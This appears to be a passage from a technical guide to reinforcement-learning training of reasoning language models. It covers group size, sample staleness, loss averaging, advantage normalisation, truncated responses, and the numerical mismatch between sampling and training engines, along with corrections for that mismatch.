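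Small groups improved quickly and then levelled off, while larger ones kept improving for longer. On the easy set, the best group size $n$ rose with the budget until it reached 512, and 2,048 did no better. On the hard set, it stopped rising at a smaller value, and 512 gave a lower final score. Hard problems need more attempts to produce a right answer, but a very large group also uses hundreds of responses on problems the policy still can't solve, which leaves fewer updates for the problems it can.

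The number of prompts, $B_p$, mattered less than the group size, $n$. On the easy set, validation reward varied by 9.2% across values of $n$ and by 1.9% across values of $B_p$. On the hard set, it varied by 3.1% and 2.2%, respectively.

On easy problems, larger groups mainly raised the share with all four test answers right, while on hard problems they raised the share with at least one right. Cheng and colleagues attribute the benefit to less *interference*, which occurs when an update for one problem makes the policy worse at another. At equal compute, runs with eight responses per prompt left more problems with almost no correct answers than runs with 128 did, even on the easy set.

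The exact values won't transfer to every run. With 500 training problems instead of 6,000, the best group size $n$ was 256, and runs with $n = 512$ overfitted. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B also benefited from groups larger than eight at high compute, but on easy problems their validation reward had stopped improving or begun to fall at $n = 128$. Only the runs on easy problems used KL and entropy terms, so they differed from the runs on hard problems in more than difficulty.

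Cheng and colleagues also changed the learning rate with the group size. They used $10^{-6}$ for 1,024 responses per update and scaled it with the square root of the number of responses. At 8,192 responses, training converged faster with this rule than with a constant rate, and was more stable than with linear scaling. With 32 prompts per update, the rule gives a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ at $n=8$ and $4\times10^{-6}$ at $n=512$, so enlarging the group without changing the learning rate does not reproduce their setup.

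For small runs, the returns from larger groups may diminish much sooner. Lian found that four responses per prompt clearly beat two, but eight were only slightly better than four. Li and colleagues found that GRPO did better with more responses per question as long as training was stable, whereas PPO did best with one. PPO's value network learns better from varied questions. Eight or sixteen responses is a sensible start for GRPO. If the reward levels off early and compute remains, a larger group is worth trying, with the number of prompts kept at the smallest value that trains stably.

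### Reusing samples

When the trainer makes several updates from one set of responses, the later updates use samples from an older policy. *Staleness* is the number of updates the policy has taken since it generated a sample. In the shopping runs, the trainer split the 256 responses into four minibatches. The first was fresh and the fourth was three updates old. A second pass over the same responses would have used samples between four and seven updates old.

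Li and colleagues tested both smaller minibatches and more passes over the same responses. They found it better to make the minibatches smaller before adding passes, because repeated passes risk overfitting to those responses. Their evidence comes from small models on long, multi-turn tasks, so it doesn't establish a safe number of passes for other tasks.

Repeating prompts is much safer than repeating responses, because the policy writes new responses each time. Tan and colleagues held total training constant and varied how often each problem appeared. Repeating problems up to 25 times did not significantly change the final test error, but repeating them 100 times led to clear overfitting.

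### How old can a sample be?

Asynchronous training runs sampling and training at the same time, so that neither has to wait for the slowest response. This makes samples stale even if the trainer uses each one only once. If a response takes ten minutes to generate and the trainer makes an update every two minutes, the response is five updates old when it arrives. Some systems load new weights while a response is in progress, so its first tokens come from an older policy than its last ones.

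The importance ratio corrects for part of this difference, but it drifts further from 1 as samples age. If a token's probability rises by 1% per update, its ratio is 1.08 after eight updates and 1.21 after nineteen. An upper clip limit of 1.2 then removes the token's gradient when the advantage is positive. Old samples therefore contribute less to training than fresh ones, although they took as much compute to generate.

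Nobody has established a maximum sample age that works everywhere. With a small KL penalty, the Countdown runs by Shah and colleagues stayed stable at staleness settings up to 20, but the runs and problems were short. Khatri and colleagues allowed a lag of up to eight updates in their large-scale recipe. A team could start with fresh samples, then raise the lag in short runs and compare held-out accuracy at equal numbers of updates. It should log the samples' actual age as well as the configured limit, because long responses tend to be the oldest.

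### Averaging the loss over tokens

Once the trainer has an advantage for each response, it has to combine the losses of thousands of tokens into one number. Suppose a batch has two prompts with two responses each. The responses to prompt A have 100 and 1,000 tokens, and both responses to prompt B have 100. The table shows each response's share of the total weight.

| Averaging | A, 100 tokens | A, 1,000 tokens | B, 100 tokens | B, 100 tokens |
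|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per response | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Per prompt | 4.5% | 45.5% | 25% | 25% |
| Per token | 7.7% | 76.9% | 7.7% | 7.7% |

Per-response averaging, as in the original GRPO, takes the mean over each response's tokens and then the mean over responses. Per-prompt averaging takes the mean over all the tokens in a prompt's group of responses and then the mean over prompts, so every prompt has equal weight. Per-token averaging takes the mean over all the tokens in the batch, so every token has equal weight. Papers often call *DAPO*'s loss token-level, but its printed formula divides by the number of tokens in one group, which is per-prompt averaging. Someone who implements per-token averaging because of the name will get different updates from those the formula gives whenever some prompts have longer responses than others.

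Per-response averaging creates a length bias. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, each token gets a weight of −0.0058 in a 100-token response but only −0.00058 in a 1,000-token one, so the policy can reduce the penalty per token by making wrong answers longer. Among right answers, the bias favors short ones, because each of their tokens gets more of the reward.

Responses from DeepSeek-R1-Zero grew longer throughout training, which many people took as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that GRPO's division by response length may explain part of this growth, because it would lengthen wrong answers even if the model were not learning to reflect. They also found the same division in several popular open-source PPO implementations, even though PPO's objective sums over tokens without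 dividing by length. They suspect that it came from pre-training code, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless.

Their alternative, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), removes both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\left(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_i\right)\right],\qquad \hat A_i=r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

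With Dr. GRPO, every token has the same weight for a given advantage. In experiments, this stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer and kept reasoning performance about the same, so the main benefit was fewer tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, recommends Dr. GRPO when responses grow longer but accuracy doesn't improve.

Other experiments agree only in part. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared two versions of a supervised method and found that training on both right and wrong responses produced longer outputs than training on right ones alone. This fits the length bias, though it could also reflect another effect of the wrong responses. Lian found that GRPO's per-response loss produced shorter responses than *DAPO*'s loss, and that the longer responses were not more accurate. The two findings on length need not conflict, because the bias favours short right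 answers as well as long wrong ones, so its overall effect on length depends on how often the policy is right.

In *Tricks or Traps?*, token-level averaging helped base models, which have had only pre-training, but did little for *aligned* models, which have also been trained to follow instructions. The aligned models had little room to improve, since RL raised their accuracy by only about 2% in the baseline runs, so the test might have missed a small benefit. Khatri and colleagues chose per-prompt averaging for their large-scale runs.

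### Dividing by the standard deviation

In the Dr. GRPO paper, Liu, Chen and colleagues' second objection is that dividing by the standard deviation gives very easy and very hard prompts more weight than they would otherwise get, which they call a difficulty bias. When almost all the responses to a prompt are right, or almost all are wrong, the standard deviation of their rewards is small, so dividing by it enlarges the advantages.

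On such prompts, the rare response in a group gets a larger advantage than responses to prompts with a 50% success rate, but the group as a whole does not. People sometimes overstate this effect, as when *What Broke &amp; Why* warns that these prompts get larger advantages. The table gives the sum of the absolute advantages in a group of eight.

| Right answers | With division | Without division |
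|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 of 8 | 5.3 | 1.75 |
| Second row as a share of the first | 66% | 44% |

The balanced group still has the most weight under both rules. The division only narrows the difference.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes what training maximises. For a large group, it is equivalent to maximising $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ for each prompt instead of the success rate $p$, so an increase from 5% to 10% counts nearly twice as much as one from 50% to 55%. A team that wants the highest average accuracy would prefer to weight equal gains equally, while one that wants progress on hard problems might prefer GRPO's weighting.

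*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulates training on 6,000 prompts, each represented only by a success rate, with groups of eight samples. Over 150 steps, GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts to 99%. It also made faster relative progress than Dr. GRPO on prompts with success rates near 0 or 1. But the simulated prompts shared no weights, so improvement on one could not make another worse, as it can in a language model.

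The division also gives a single checker error a large influence in a near-unanimous group, as in the earlier example of 16 right answers. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and the checker accepts one, that answer's advantage is +2.65 with the division and +0.875 without it.

*Tricks or Traps?* tested each technique in one codebase to resolve the conflicting advice, using Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters and datasets of three difficulties. Removing the standard deviation made training more stable and effective on easy data, where most rewards were the same. As the paper describes it, that experiment used normalisation across the batch, so it doesn't directly test GRPO's division by the standard deviation within each group.

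The paper's preferred method subtracts the group's mean and divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If 40% of the batch's responses are right, every prompt's advantages are divided by 0.49, so no prompt gains weight for being easy or hard. A lone right answer in a group of eight gets an advantage of +1.79. With token-level averaging and PPO's ordinary clipped loss, this method beat GRPO and *DAPO* on average across six mathematics benchmarks. If the batch's mean were subtracted instead of the group's, a group with eight right answers would have positive advantages instead of zero, so it would contribute to the update, mostly as noise.

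Removing the standard deviation doesn't fix every unstable run. It made no difference when Li and colleagues tried it on the shopping task, where GRPO training of Qwen3-1.7B kept collapsing. Removing the KL penalty had little effect, and using more questions with fewer responses to each only delayed the collapse. PPO with a value network trained without collapsing. Li and colleagues attribute the collapses to GRPO giving every turn of a long interaction the same advantage, which changing the divisor can't fix. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) also repeated, with Dr. GRPO, its comparison of training on right and wrong responses, and the performance trends stayed the same.

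For single-turn problems, a reasonable default is to subtract the group's mean reward from each reward, then either divide by the batch's standard deviation or skip the division. The two options differ mainly in scale, so the learning rate and any limit on the gradient's size are worth checking when switching between them.

### Truncated responses

A response that reaches the token limit usually has no final answer and gets a reward of 0, even if its reasoning was sound. Lian reports that a model with 950 million parameters scored 52.2% on MATH-500 with a limit of 2,500 tokens and 73.4% with 16,000. In training with the shorter limit, roughly 29% of the answers the model could have got right would get no reward. These behave like false negatives and occur mostly on problems that need long solutions.

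Whether an unfinished answer should get a reward of 0 depends on how people will use the model. If the same limit applies in deployment, the answer is useless and 0 is correct. If the limit exists only to save training compute, the 0 penalises reasoning that the team wants to keep.

*Overlong filtering* leaves truncated responses out of the loss. In *Tricks or Traps?*, this improved accuracy and clarity on tasks with short to medium-length reasoning but helped little on tasks with long reasoning. This is possibly because a short limit cuts off many sound solutions, while responses that reach a very long limit are more likely to be repetitive, and filtering them out removes the penalty for repetition. *DAPO* instead adjusts the reward for overlong responses.

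A team that filters out truncated responses also has to decide whether they count toward the baseline. Suppose a group of eight has two right answers, four wrong ones and two truncated ones. If the truncated responses count as zeros, the mean reward is 0.25. If the software removes them first, the mean is 0.33, and a right answer's advantage before any division falls from 0.75 to 0.67. If the team instead keeps truncated responses in the loss, per-response averaging gives each of their tokens the smallest penalty, because they are the longest responses in the batch. At a limit of 8,192 tokens, each token in a truncated response gets about a sixteenth of the penalty on a token in a 500-token wrong answer.

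A team should log the share of truncated responses separately from the reward and read a sample of them. If most are sound but unfinished, the team should raise the length limit or filter them out. If most are repetitive, it should keep the zero reward and stop averaging the loss per response.

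## Making the sampling engine and the training engine agree

Clip ranges, KL estimates and corrections for staleness all depend on the probability a token had when the policy sampled it. In most RL systems, two programs can compute this probability, and their results differ. A *sampling engine* such as vLLM or SGLang generates the responses, because it does this much faster than training software can. A *training engine* such as FSDP or Megatron then computes the gradients. The difference between the probabilities the two engines compute for the same token with the same weights is called the *training-inference mismatch*.

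### Why the same weights give different probabilities

Computers round after arithmetic operations, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. BF16, the usual number format for this work, keeps only 8 significant binary digits, and between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s together first gives 258. GPU software usually does long sums at a higher precision and rounds afterwards, which makes these errors smaller but doesn't remove them.

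The two engines add numbers in different orders because they use different *kernels*, the GPU routines for operations such as matrix multiplication. Even a single kernel can give different results for the same input, because the GPU may split a sum differently when the batch size changes. A token's probability can therefore depend on how many other requests the engine is processing. The sampling engine also works one token at a time, while the training engine processes the finished response in one pass.

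*ScaleRLT* (2026) measured the mismatch between the two engines for looped transformers, which reuse the same layers several times. With weights in FP32, a format with 24 bits of precision, the engines' log-probabilities differed by more than $10^{-5}$ on about 1% of tokens in 96-token responses. At 4,096 tokens, this rose to about 18%, even with a batch size of one. With BF16 weights, 89–98% of tokens differed by more than $10^{-5}$. The largest difference was 1.6, which means one engine gave the token about five times the probability the other did.

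Differences that large are rare, but even small ones can change which token ranks highest. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* gives an example in which an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers". After "states", the sampling engine ranked "that" highest, while the training engine ranked a colon followed by a line break highest.

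In mixture-of-experts models, rounding differences can also send a token through a different part of the network. At each layer, a router scores the experts and activates the few with the highest scores, so a rounding difference can change the selection when two scores are nearly equal. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared the engines' log-probabilities for the most likely tokens at 6,000 positions. The log-probabilities differed by more than 0.5 for 0.003% of these tokens in a dense model, which uses all of its weights for every token, and for 9.9% in a mixture-of-experts model.

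On average, the engines chose different experts in 3.7 of that model's 24 layers, and they agreed in every layer at only 8% of positions. At positions where they disagreed in seven or more layers, 18.5% of log-probabilities differed by more than 0.5, compared with 4.5% where they agreed in every layer. Those 4.5% may differ because disagreements earlier in the text had already changed the model's internal state. Routing therefore explains much of the gap between the two kinds of model, but perhaps not all of it.

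### How on-policy training becomes off-policy

Suppose the policy chooses between tokens A and B. The training engine gives each a probability of 0.5, but the sampling engine gives A only 0.4. As in the earlier two-token example, the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If the samples followed the training engine's probabilities, these would average to zero, so giving both tokens the same advantage would have no effect. Under the sampling engine's probabilities, the average is

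$$0.4\times0.5+0.6\times(-0.5)=-0.1$$

Giving both tokens the same positive advantage now makes A less likely, even though the reward doesn't favour B. Subtracting the group's mean reward cancels much of this drift, but only if the mismatch is about the same in correct and incorrect responses.

The effect resembles staleness, since both mean that the samples come from a different distribution than training assumes. But shortening the lag doesn't help, because as *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the numerical gap remains even at zero lag. Some systems sample in an 8-bit format to save time, which widens the gap and makes a correction necessary.

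PPO clipping and other corrections that help with stale samples may not help with numerical mismatch either. According to the zero-mismatch study, Marek and Ryabinin found that they fail in this case. Their remedy, *score centering*, subtracts the average gradient under the sampling engine from each gradient. In the example, this changes the two gradients to +0.6 and −0.4, whose average under the sampling engine is zero again.

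### Training with the mismatch removed

Early evidence that mismatch causes collapse was indirect. *When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) describes four GRPO runs in which a 14-billion-parameter model learned to reason with tools. In all four, the gradient suddenly exploded and the model collapsed. The usual fixes didn't help. Two of the runs made only one update per batch, so reusing old samples couldn't be the cause, and the team began to suspect the software.

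*VeXact*, a sampling engine released with the zero-mismatch study, allows a direct test. It uses the same model code and kernels as the training engine, and its kernels always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. The two engines therefore compute bit-for-bit identical probabilities.

The main experiment used REINFORCE, a plain policy gradient that makes one update per batch and has no clipping that could hide the effect. The model was a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts, trained on the *DAPO* mathematics problems in batches of 512, with responses of up to 20,480 tokens, on 64 H100 GPUs. One run sampled with vLLM and the other with VeXact. As described at the start, the vLLM run fell to a training reward of 0.255 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.067, while the VeXact run reached 0.753 and 0.534.

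The two runs differed only in the mismatch, so this is good evidence that the vLLM run would not have collapsed when it did if the mismatch had been absent. The comparison is a single pair of runs with one seed, so it doesn't show how often mismatch causes collapse. A 1.7-billion-parameter dense model showed the same contrast under REINFORCE. In GRPO experiments with that model, VeXact also stayed stable with two other seeds and was the more stable engine on a second dataset. All of these experiments used mathematics.

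### Two ways to get the old probability

PPO and GRPO compute an importance ratio by dividing a token's current probability by its old one. The old probability can come from either engine. With *recomputation*, the training engine scores the sampled tokens again before the first update. With *bypass*, the trainer uses the probabilities that the sampling engine recorded. If the sampling engine gave a token probability 0.40 and the training engine gives it 0.50, the ratio before any update is 0.50/0.50 = 1 under recomputation and 0.50/0.40 = 1.25 under bypass.

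Bypass and recomputation both failed when the 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained with GRPO and four updates per batch. Under bypass, the training reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. Under recomputation, it went through the slow, two-stage collapse mentioned earlier and ended near zero. VeXact kept the reward at about 0.93.

During the first 700 steps of the recomputation run, the average KL divergence from the old policy stayed nearly flat, even though the reward fell by half. This is because recomputation takes both probabilities in the ratio from the training engine, so the KL estimate reflects only how far the weights have moved since the batch began. In the example, the estimate is zero even though the engines differ by 25%.

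The problem did appear when the researchers split the tokens by the sign of their advantage and compared each token's contribution to the loss under the two possible old probabilities. With VeXact, the contributions were identical. With vLLM, recomputation shifted them more for tokens with negative advantages than for those with positive ones, a bias that an average over all tokens can hide.

Bypass uses the correct old probability, but the gradient improves the training engine's version of the policy, while the sampling engine generates the next batch. In the first 10 steps of a run on grade-school mathematics, 17.3% of token probabilities moved against the sign of their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

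This can't be the full explanation, because a correction that uses the same gradients worked much better, as described below. Clipping may also contribute. The token in the example has a ratio of 1.25 before the first update, which is already above an upper limit of 1.2, so if its advantage is positive, it never contributes a gradient.

### Bringing the engines closer together

One way to reduce the mismatch is to compute the model's output layer in FP32 instead of BF16. This layer produces a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so rounding a logit in that range can change it by up to 0.0625 and the token's odds by about 6%. FP32 numbers in the same range are about two millionths apart. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the FP32 output layer to the AI company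 MiniMax, and Khatri and colleagues use one in their large-scale recipe. It was also part of the vLLM upgrade that restored the reward curve seen with the old engine. Using FP32 here takes little extra compute, but it can't correct differences that arose in earlier layers.

One approach is to run both engines in FP16, which takes as much memory as BF16 but keeps 11 binary digits instead of 8. Its range is narrower, so small gradients can round to zero unless the software multiplies the loss by a constant first. The zero-mismatch study cites two groups that found FP16 more stable, but independent tests have been less encouraging. In three mixture-of-experts models, Yu and colleagues found that it raised average accuracy by 0.03 to 0.27 points, well within the variation between seeds. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter dense model that collapsed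 in FP16 much as it had in BF16.

*Matching kernels* removes the mismatch at its source. In the setup described in *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on a training system, both engines run the same attention kernel and use matrix multiplications whose results don't depend on the batch size. The sampling engine then scores each finished response in one pass, as the training engine does. In a run with a 4-billion-parameter dense model, sampling took longer than in the ordinary setup, but the reward curves matched. Exact agreement therefore isn't always worth the slower sampling, at least for a dense model that trains well without it.

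In routing replay, the sampling engine records which experts it used for each token, and the training engine uses the same ones. The mixture-of-experts model that Yu and colleagues measured activates four experts in each of 24 layers, so the system must store 96 expert indices per token, or 96,000 for a 1,000-token response. Replay removes the mismatch in expert choice but leaves the other rounding differences.

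*MOLT* (2026), which describes a training framework, reports the largest public test. A 753-billion-parameter model was trained with routing replay for 28 updates on 256 GPUs. The engines' log-probabilities differed by 0.0003 to 0.0012 throughout, and a filter for mismatched responses removed none. Two engines can therefore agree closely at that scale, but the test provides little evidence about stability because the run was short and the reward stayed level at about 0.56.

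### Weighting the samples

The other remedies accept the mismatch and change how much each token counts. Let $p$ be the sampled token's old probability in the training engine and $q$ its probability in the sampling engine. The correct weight for a token, given the text before it, is $k=p/q$ (unrelated to the KL estimators $k_1$ to $k_3$). Multiplying the recomputed importance ratio by $k$ gives

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{p}\times\frac{p}{q}=\frac{\pi_\theta}{q}$$

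This is the ratio that bypass uses, but here the clip applies only to $\pi_\theta/p$, so the mismatch doesn't use up the clip range.

Exact weights are noisy because a few tokens have a very large $k$. *Truncated importance sampling* (TIS) therefore replaces $k$ with $\min(k,C)$, usually with $C=2$. *SciWalker* (2026), which trains models on scientific programming problems, uses this cap, computes the weights before the update begins and then holds them constant. *ClawGym II* (2026) applies TIS to agents, after making sure that training uses exactly the tokens the policy sampled. Masking goes further and drops tokens with extreme weights. IcePop, for example, gives a token zero weight if $k$ is below 0.5 or above 5.

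Yu and colleagues argue that a fixed limit on $k$ treats confident and unconfident tokens differently. They measure the disagreement between the engines as a difference in log-odds:

$$e=\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Rearranging gives $\frac{1-q}{q}=\frac{1-p}{p}\exp(e)$. Adding 1 to both sides and multiplying by $p$ gives

$$k=p+(1-p)\exp(e)$$

With $e=1$, the ratio is 0.99 + 0.01 × 2.718 = 1.02 for a token with $p=0.99$, and 0.1 + 0.9 × 2.718 = 2.55 for one with $p=0.1$. The engines disagree by the same amount in log-odds on both tokens, but capping the ratio at 2 affects only the second. In their measurements, the spread of $e$ changed by less than a factor of two across confidence levels, while the spread of $\log k$ changed by a factor of about 300,000.

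Their method, *calibrated importance sampling* (CIS), therefore limits $\exp(e)$ to $1+\lambda$, which is the same as limiting $k$ to $1+\lambda(1-p)$. They use $\lambda=2.3$ and replace $1-p$ with 0.005 when $1-p$ is smaller, because otherwise the cap would act on rounding errors in the stored probabilities. The table shows each method's weight for four tokens.

| Method | $p=0.99$, $e=1$ | $p=0.1$, $e=1$ | $p=0.99$, $e=2$ | $p=0.1$, $e=2$ |
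|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.02 | 2.55 | 1.06 | 6.75 |
| TIS, cap of 2 | 1.02 | 2 | 1.06 | 2 |
| IcePop, 0.5 to 5 | 1.02 | 2.55 | 1.06 | 0 |
| CIS | 1.02 | 2.55 | 1.02 | 3.07 |

About 1% of sampled tokens in the mixture-of-experts model had a displacement larger than 1 in either direction, and 0.1% had a displacement larger than 2. CIS leaves both tokens with $e=1$ unchanged and reduces both tokens with $e=2$.

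Where a method puts its limits can matter more than how many tokens it affects. When Yu and colleagues lowered the TIS cap to 1.13, the cap affected 4.3% of tokens, about as many as CIS did. But one model's average accuracy was only 8.9% after training with this cap, compared with 34.8% with CIS and 28.9% before training. Raising the smallest weights brought accuracy down to 6.0%.

### Correcting whole responses

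Token weights correct for the choice of the next token but not for how often the sampling engine produces the text before it. Correcting for that requires multiplying $k$ across all the tokens in the response, and the product quickly becomes very large or very small. If the log-probabilities differ by a random amount of about 0.1 at each token, the total difference after 300 tokens is typically about $0.1\sqrt{300}=1.7$, which corresponds to a factor of more than five in the product. Yu and colleagues tested a rule that drops a response when its product falls outside 0.5 to 2, and the rule dropped 95% of responses.

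One solution is to take the geometric mean of the token ratios, which doesn't grow with length. According to *When Speed Kills Stability*, the verl library added this rule and *DeepSeek-V3.2* adopted it.

The VeXact experiments tested rejection rules against a run with no mismatch, which shows how much of the damage each one repairs. Rejecting responses by the mismatch ratio $k$ worked better than rejecting them by the importance ratio under bypass, which also includes ordinary learning. The reward came closest to that of VeXact when the researchers combined TIS, with a cap of 2, and rejection of any response for which

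$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(k_t-1-\log k_t\right)>0.001$$

This limit is very strict for a sum, because a single token whose log-probabilities differ by 0.05 exceeds it. If a library averages over the tokens, every token could differ by 0.04 and the response would still pass. A team that copies the threshold should check whether its software computes a sum or an average, and log the share of responses it rejects.

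### What the corrections achieve

Yu and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models on 7,473 grade-school mathematics problems. Each run had 87 updates, with responses of up to 1,024 tokens. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with the standard deviation over three seeds.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
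| No correction | 31.0 ± 0.2 | 35.8 ± 1.1 | 68.3 ± 0.3 |
| FP16, no correction | 31.0 ± 0.4 | 36.1 ± 0.6 | 68.5 ± 0.3 |
| Exact weights | 32.5 ± 1.2 | 35.5 ± 0.3 | 68.7 ± 0.3 |
| TIS | 31.4 ± 2.5 | 36.0 ± 0.5 | 69.1 ± 0.3 |
| IcePop | 34.2 ± 0.6 | 36.7 ± 0.7 | 69.0 ± 0.5 |
| Dropping responses by the product | 31.2 ± 0.7 | 36.1 ± 0.7 | 68.7 ± 0.2 |
| CIS | 34.8 ± 0.3 | 37.2 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 0.6 |

CIS had the highest average on all three models, but its lead is small and the comparison favours it, because Yu and colleagues chose its threshold from a small grid on the first model and left the other methods at their default settings. The other positive thresholds they tried on that model gave averages between 32.5 and 34.1, all slightly below IcePop's. The other two models are a fairer test because the threshold was already fixed. CIS beat IcePop on those by 0.4 and 0.9 points.

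Besides leaving out the weights, the uncorrected runs also skipped the step in which the training engine scores the samples again, so they probably used the sampling engine's probabilities, as in bypass. Some of their disadvantage could come from that choice rather than from the missing weights.

None of these weights takes much compute. Compared with no correction, the token-level methods changed the time per step by −0.5% to +3.5%. The two methods that weight or drop whole responses took 14% and 18% longer, partly because their policies produced longer responses. The drawback of exact weights was a gradient norm that peaked at about 70, compared with less than 4 for TIS, IcePop and CIS.

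### Mismatch that grows during training

Mismatch can grow a great deal during a run, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as a problem of optimisation rather than a fixed property of the software. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, with one update per batch. Held-out accuracy collapsed at about step 300, just as the mismatch rose sharply. Of the importance-sampling corrections they tried, only token-level TIS prevented the collapse. Most of the others delayed it, but the eventual collapse was worse than with no correction.

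Lowering the learning rate to $10^{-7}$ kept the mismatch between the sampling and training engines small, even though neither engine was changed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that large, noisy updates move the weights into regions where rounding errors have a greater effect.

They lower the learning rate during the run, because a low rate from the start would waste the stable early steps. In their experiments, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 at around step 100, long before the collapse. They multiply the step number of this surge by 1.8 and halve the learning rate each time that many steps pass, until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. With a surge at step 110, the interval is 198 steps, so a rate of $10^{-6}$ falls to $5\times10^{-7}$ at step 198 and reaches its minimum at step 792.

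This schedule stabilised the 4-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter one, as well as runs in FP16 and runs with masking. Adding it to TIS also raised accuracy. The factor of 1.8 is less certain, because it comes from trying three intervals on each of two models. For the smaller model, intervals of 125 and 204 steps both worked, while 250 only delayed the collapse.

The two accounts conflict less than the title *Beyond Precision* suggests. VeXact removed the mismatch without changing the learning rate, and training stayed stable, so mismatch was necessary for the collapses in those experiments. Zhang and colleagues kept the same engines and lowered the learning rate, which also stabilised training. Their experiment shows that the optimiser affects the size of the mismatch. It does not show that mismatch caused the collapse, because a lower learning rate reduces many kinds of instability.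 The collapse in FP16 does not rule out a numerical cause either, since FP16 leaves some of the mismatch in place. Running their model on engines that match exactly would settle the question. If it still collapsed near step 300, something other than mismatch would be responsible.

Their measure of mismatch, as printed, sums log-probabilities over each response before comparing the engines, so longer responses can raise it even if the difference per token stays the same.

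In *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism for why the mismatch between the two engines grows. When the software systematically gives some kinds of token too much or too little weight, training optimizes a slightly different objective from the intended one. They call this *objective-level hacking*, by analogy with a policy that exploits a faulty reward. They claim that optimizing the wrong objective increases the mismatch, which distorts the weights further.

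They tested this on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, measuring mismatch by the standard deviation of $k$ across tokens. TIS slowed the growth of the mismatch. Surprisingly, tightening the upper limit for token-level clipping from 0.28 to 0.2 sped it up. With GSPO, which clips whole responses, the mismatch didn't grow abnormally.

They then distorted GSPO by multiplying the weight of every token with probability below 0.1 by a fixed factor. A factor of 1.2 was enough to make the mismatch grow, and factors of 2 and 3 made it grow faster. Reducing the weight of these tokens also caused growth, but random weights that averaged 1 did not. This is good evidence that biased token weights can increase mismatch in such a model. It doesn't show that the mismatch caused the accompanying loss of accuracy, because a distorted objective could also harm accuracy directly.

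The mismatch between the two engines can grow even when a run is going well. In the runs by Yu and colleagues, the largest difference in log-probability stayed near 10 without a correction but rose to 27 with CIS and 38 with TIS, and both corrected runs reached higher training rewards than the uncorrected one. They attribute the rise to the policy becoming more confident. A team should therefore check held-out accuracy before deciding that a growing mismatch means a run is in trouble.

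### Checking the engines before a run

A team can find many faults by scoring a few hundred sampled responses in both engines with the starting weights. The sampling engine has to record the raw log-probability at the moment it samples each token. Averaged over the samples, $k$ should then be very close to 1, because

$$\sum_a q(a)\,\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}=\sum_a p(a)=1$$

Yu and colleagues measured 1.0000 for both the dense model and the mixture-of-experts model. The median of $\log k$ should be close to zero, and a larger value suggests a bug rather than rounding. They used this check to find that one attention routine had let responses packed into the same sequence influence one another. Another useful control is to score the same text twice in the training engine, which gave them a difference of exactly zero.

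The test should demand near-perfect agreement only if the kernels match. Long responses would exceed a limit of $10^{-5}$ even in FP32, as the looped-transformer measurements show. The correction also needs testing on tokens with a probability of exactly 1, which are common in low-precision formats. Yu and colleagues tested a masking rule that compares the engines by a KL divergence, and the calculation became undefined or infinite on these tokens. The software treated these results as extreme and masked 22% of all tokens. Fixing the arithmetic reduced this to 0.45%.

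For a dense model, an FP32 output layer and TIS with a cap of 2 are a reasonable start, because both take little compute. A mixture-of-experts model also needs routing replay or close monitoring of the largest values of $k$. If the mismatch still grows and held-out accuracy falls, the next thing to try is restarting from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate, though Dong and colleagues found that restarting alone did not prevent another collapse. Matching kernels are most useful as a diagnostic. If a short run with them stays stable where the ordinary run collapses, the mismatch between the engines is the cause.

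## Diagnosing a run that is going wrong

When the reward starts to fall, it makes sense to read the logs and saved responses before changing a setting, because they often narrow down the cause without any new training. Lowering the learning rate or raising the KL coefficient may save the run, but it does not identify the cause, because smaller steps delay almost every kind of collapse. A faulty checker or a wrong chat template would remain and damage the next run.

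### Responses and reward components

It is best to start by reading a few dozen responses from before the trouble and a few dozen from after it, on the same prompts and with their rewards. Reading makes it easy to spot repetition, empty answers, missing end-of-text tokens and right answers marked wrong, which are hard to see in a training curve.

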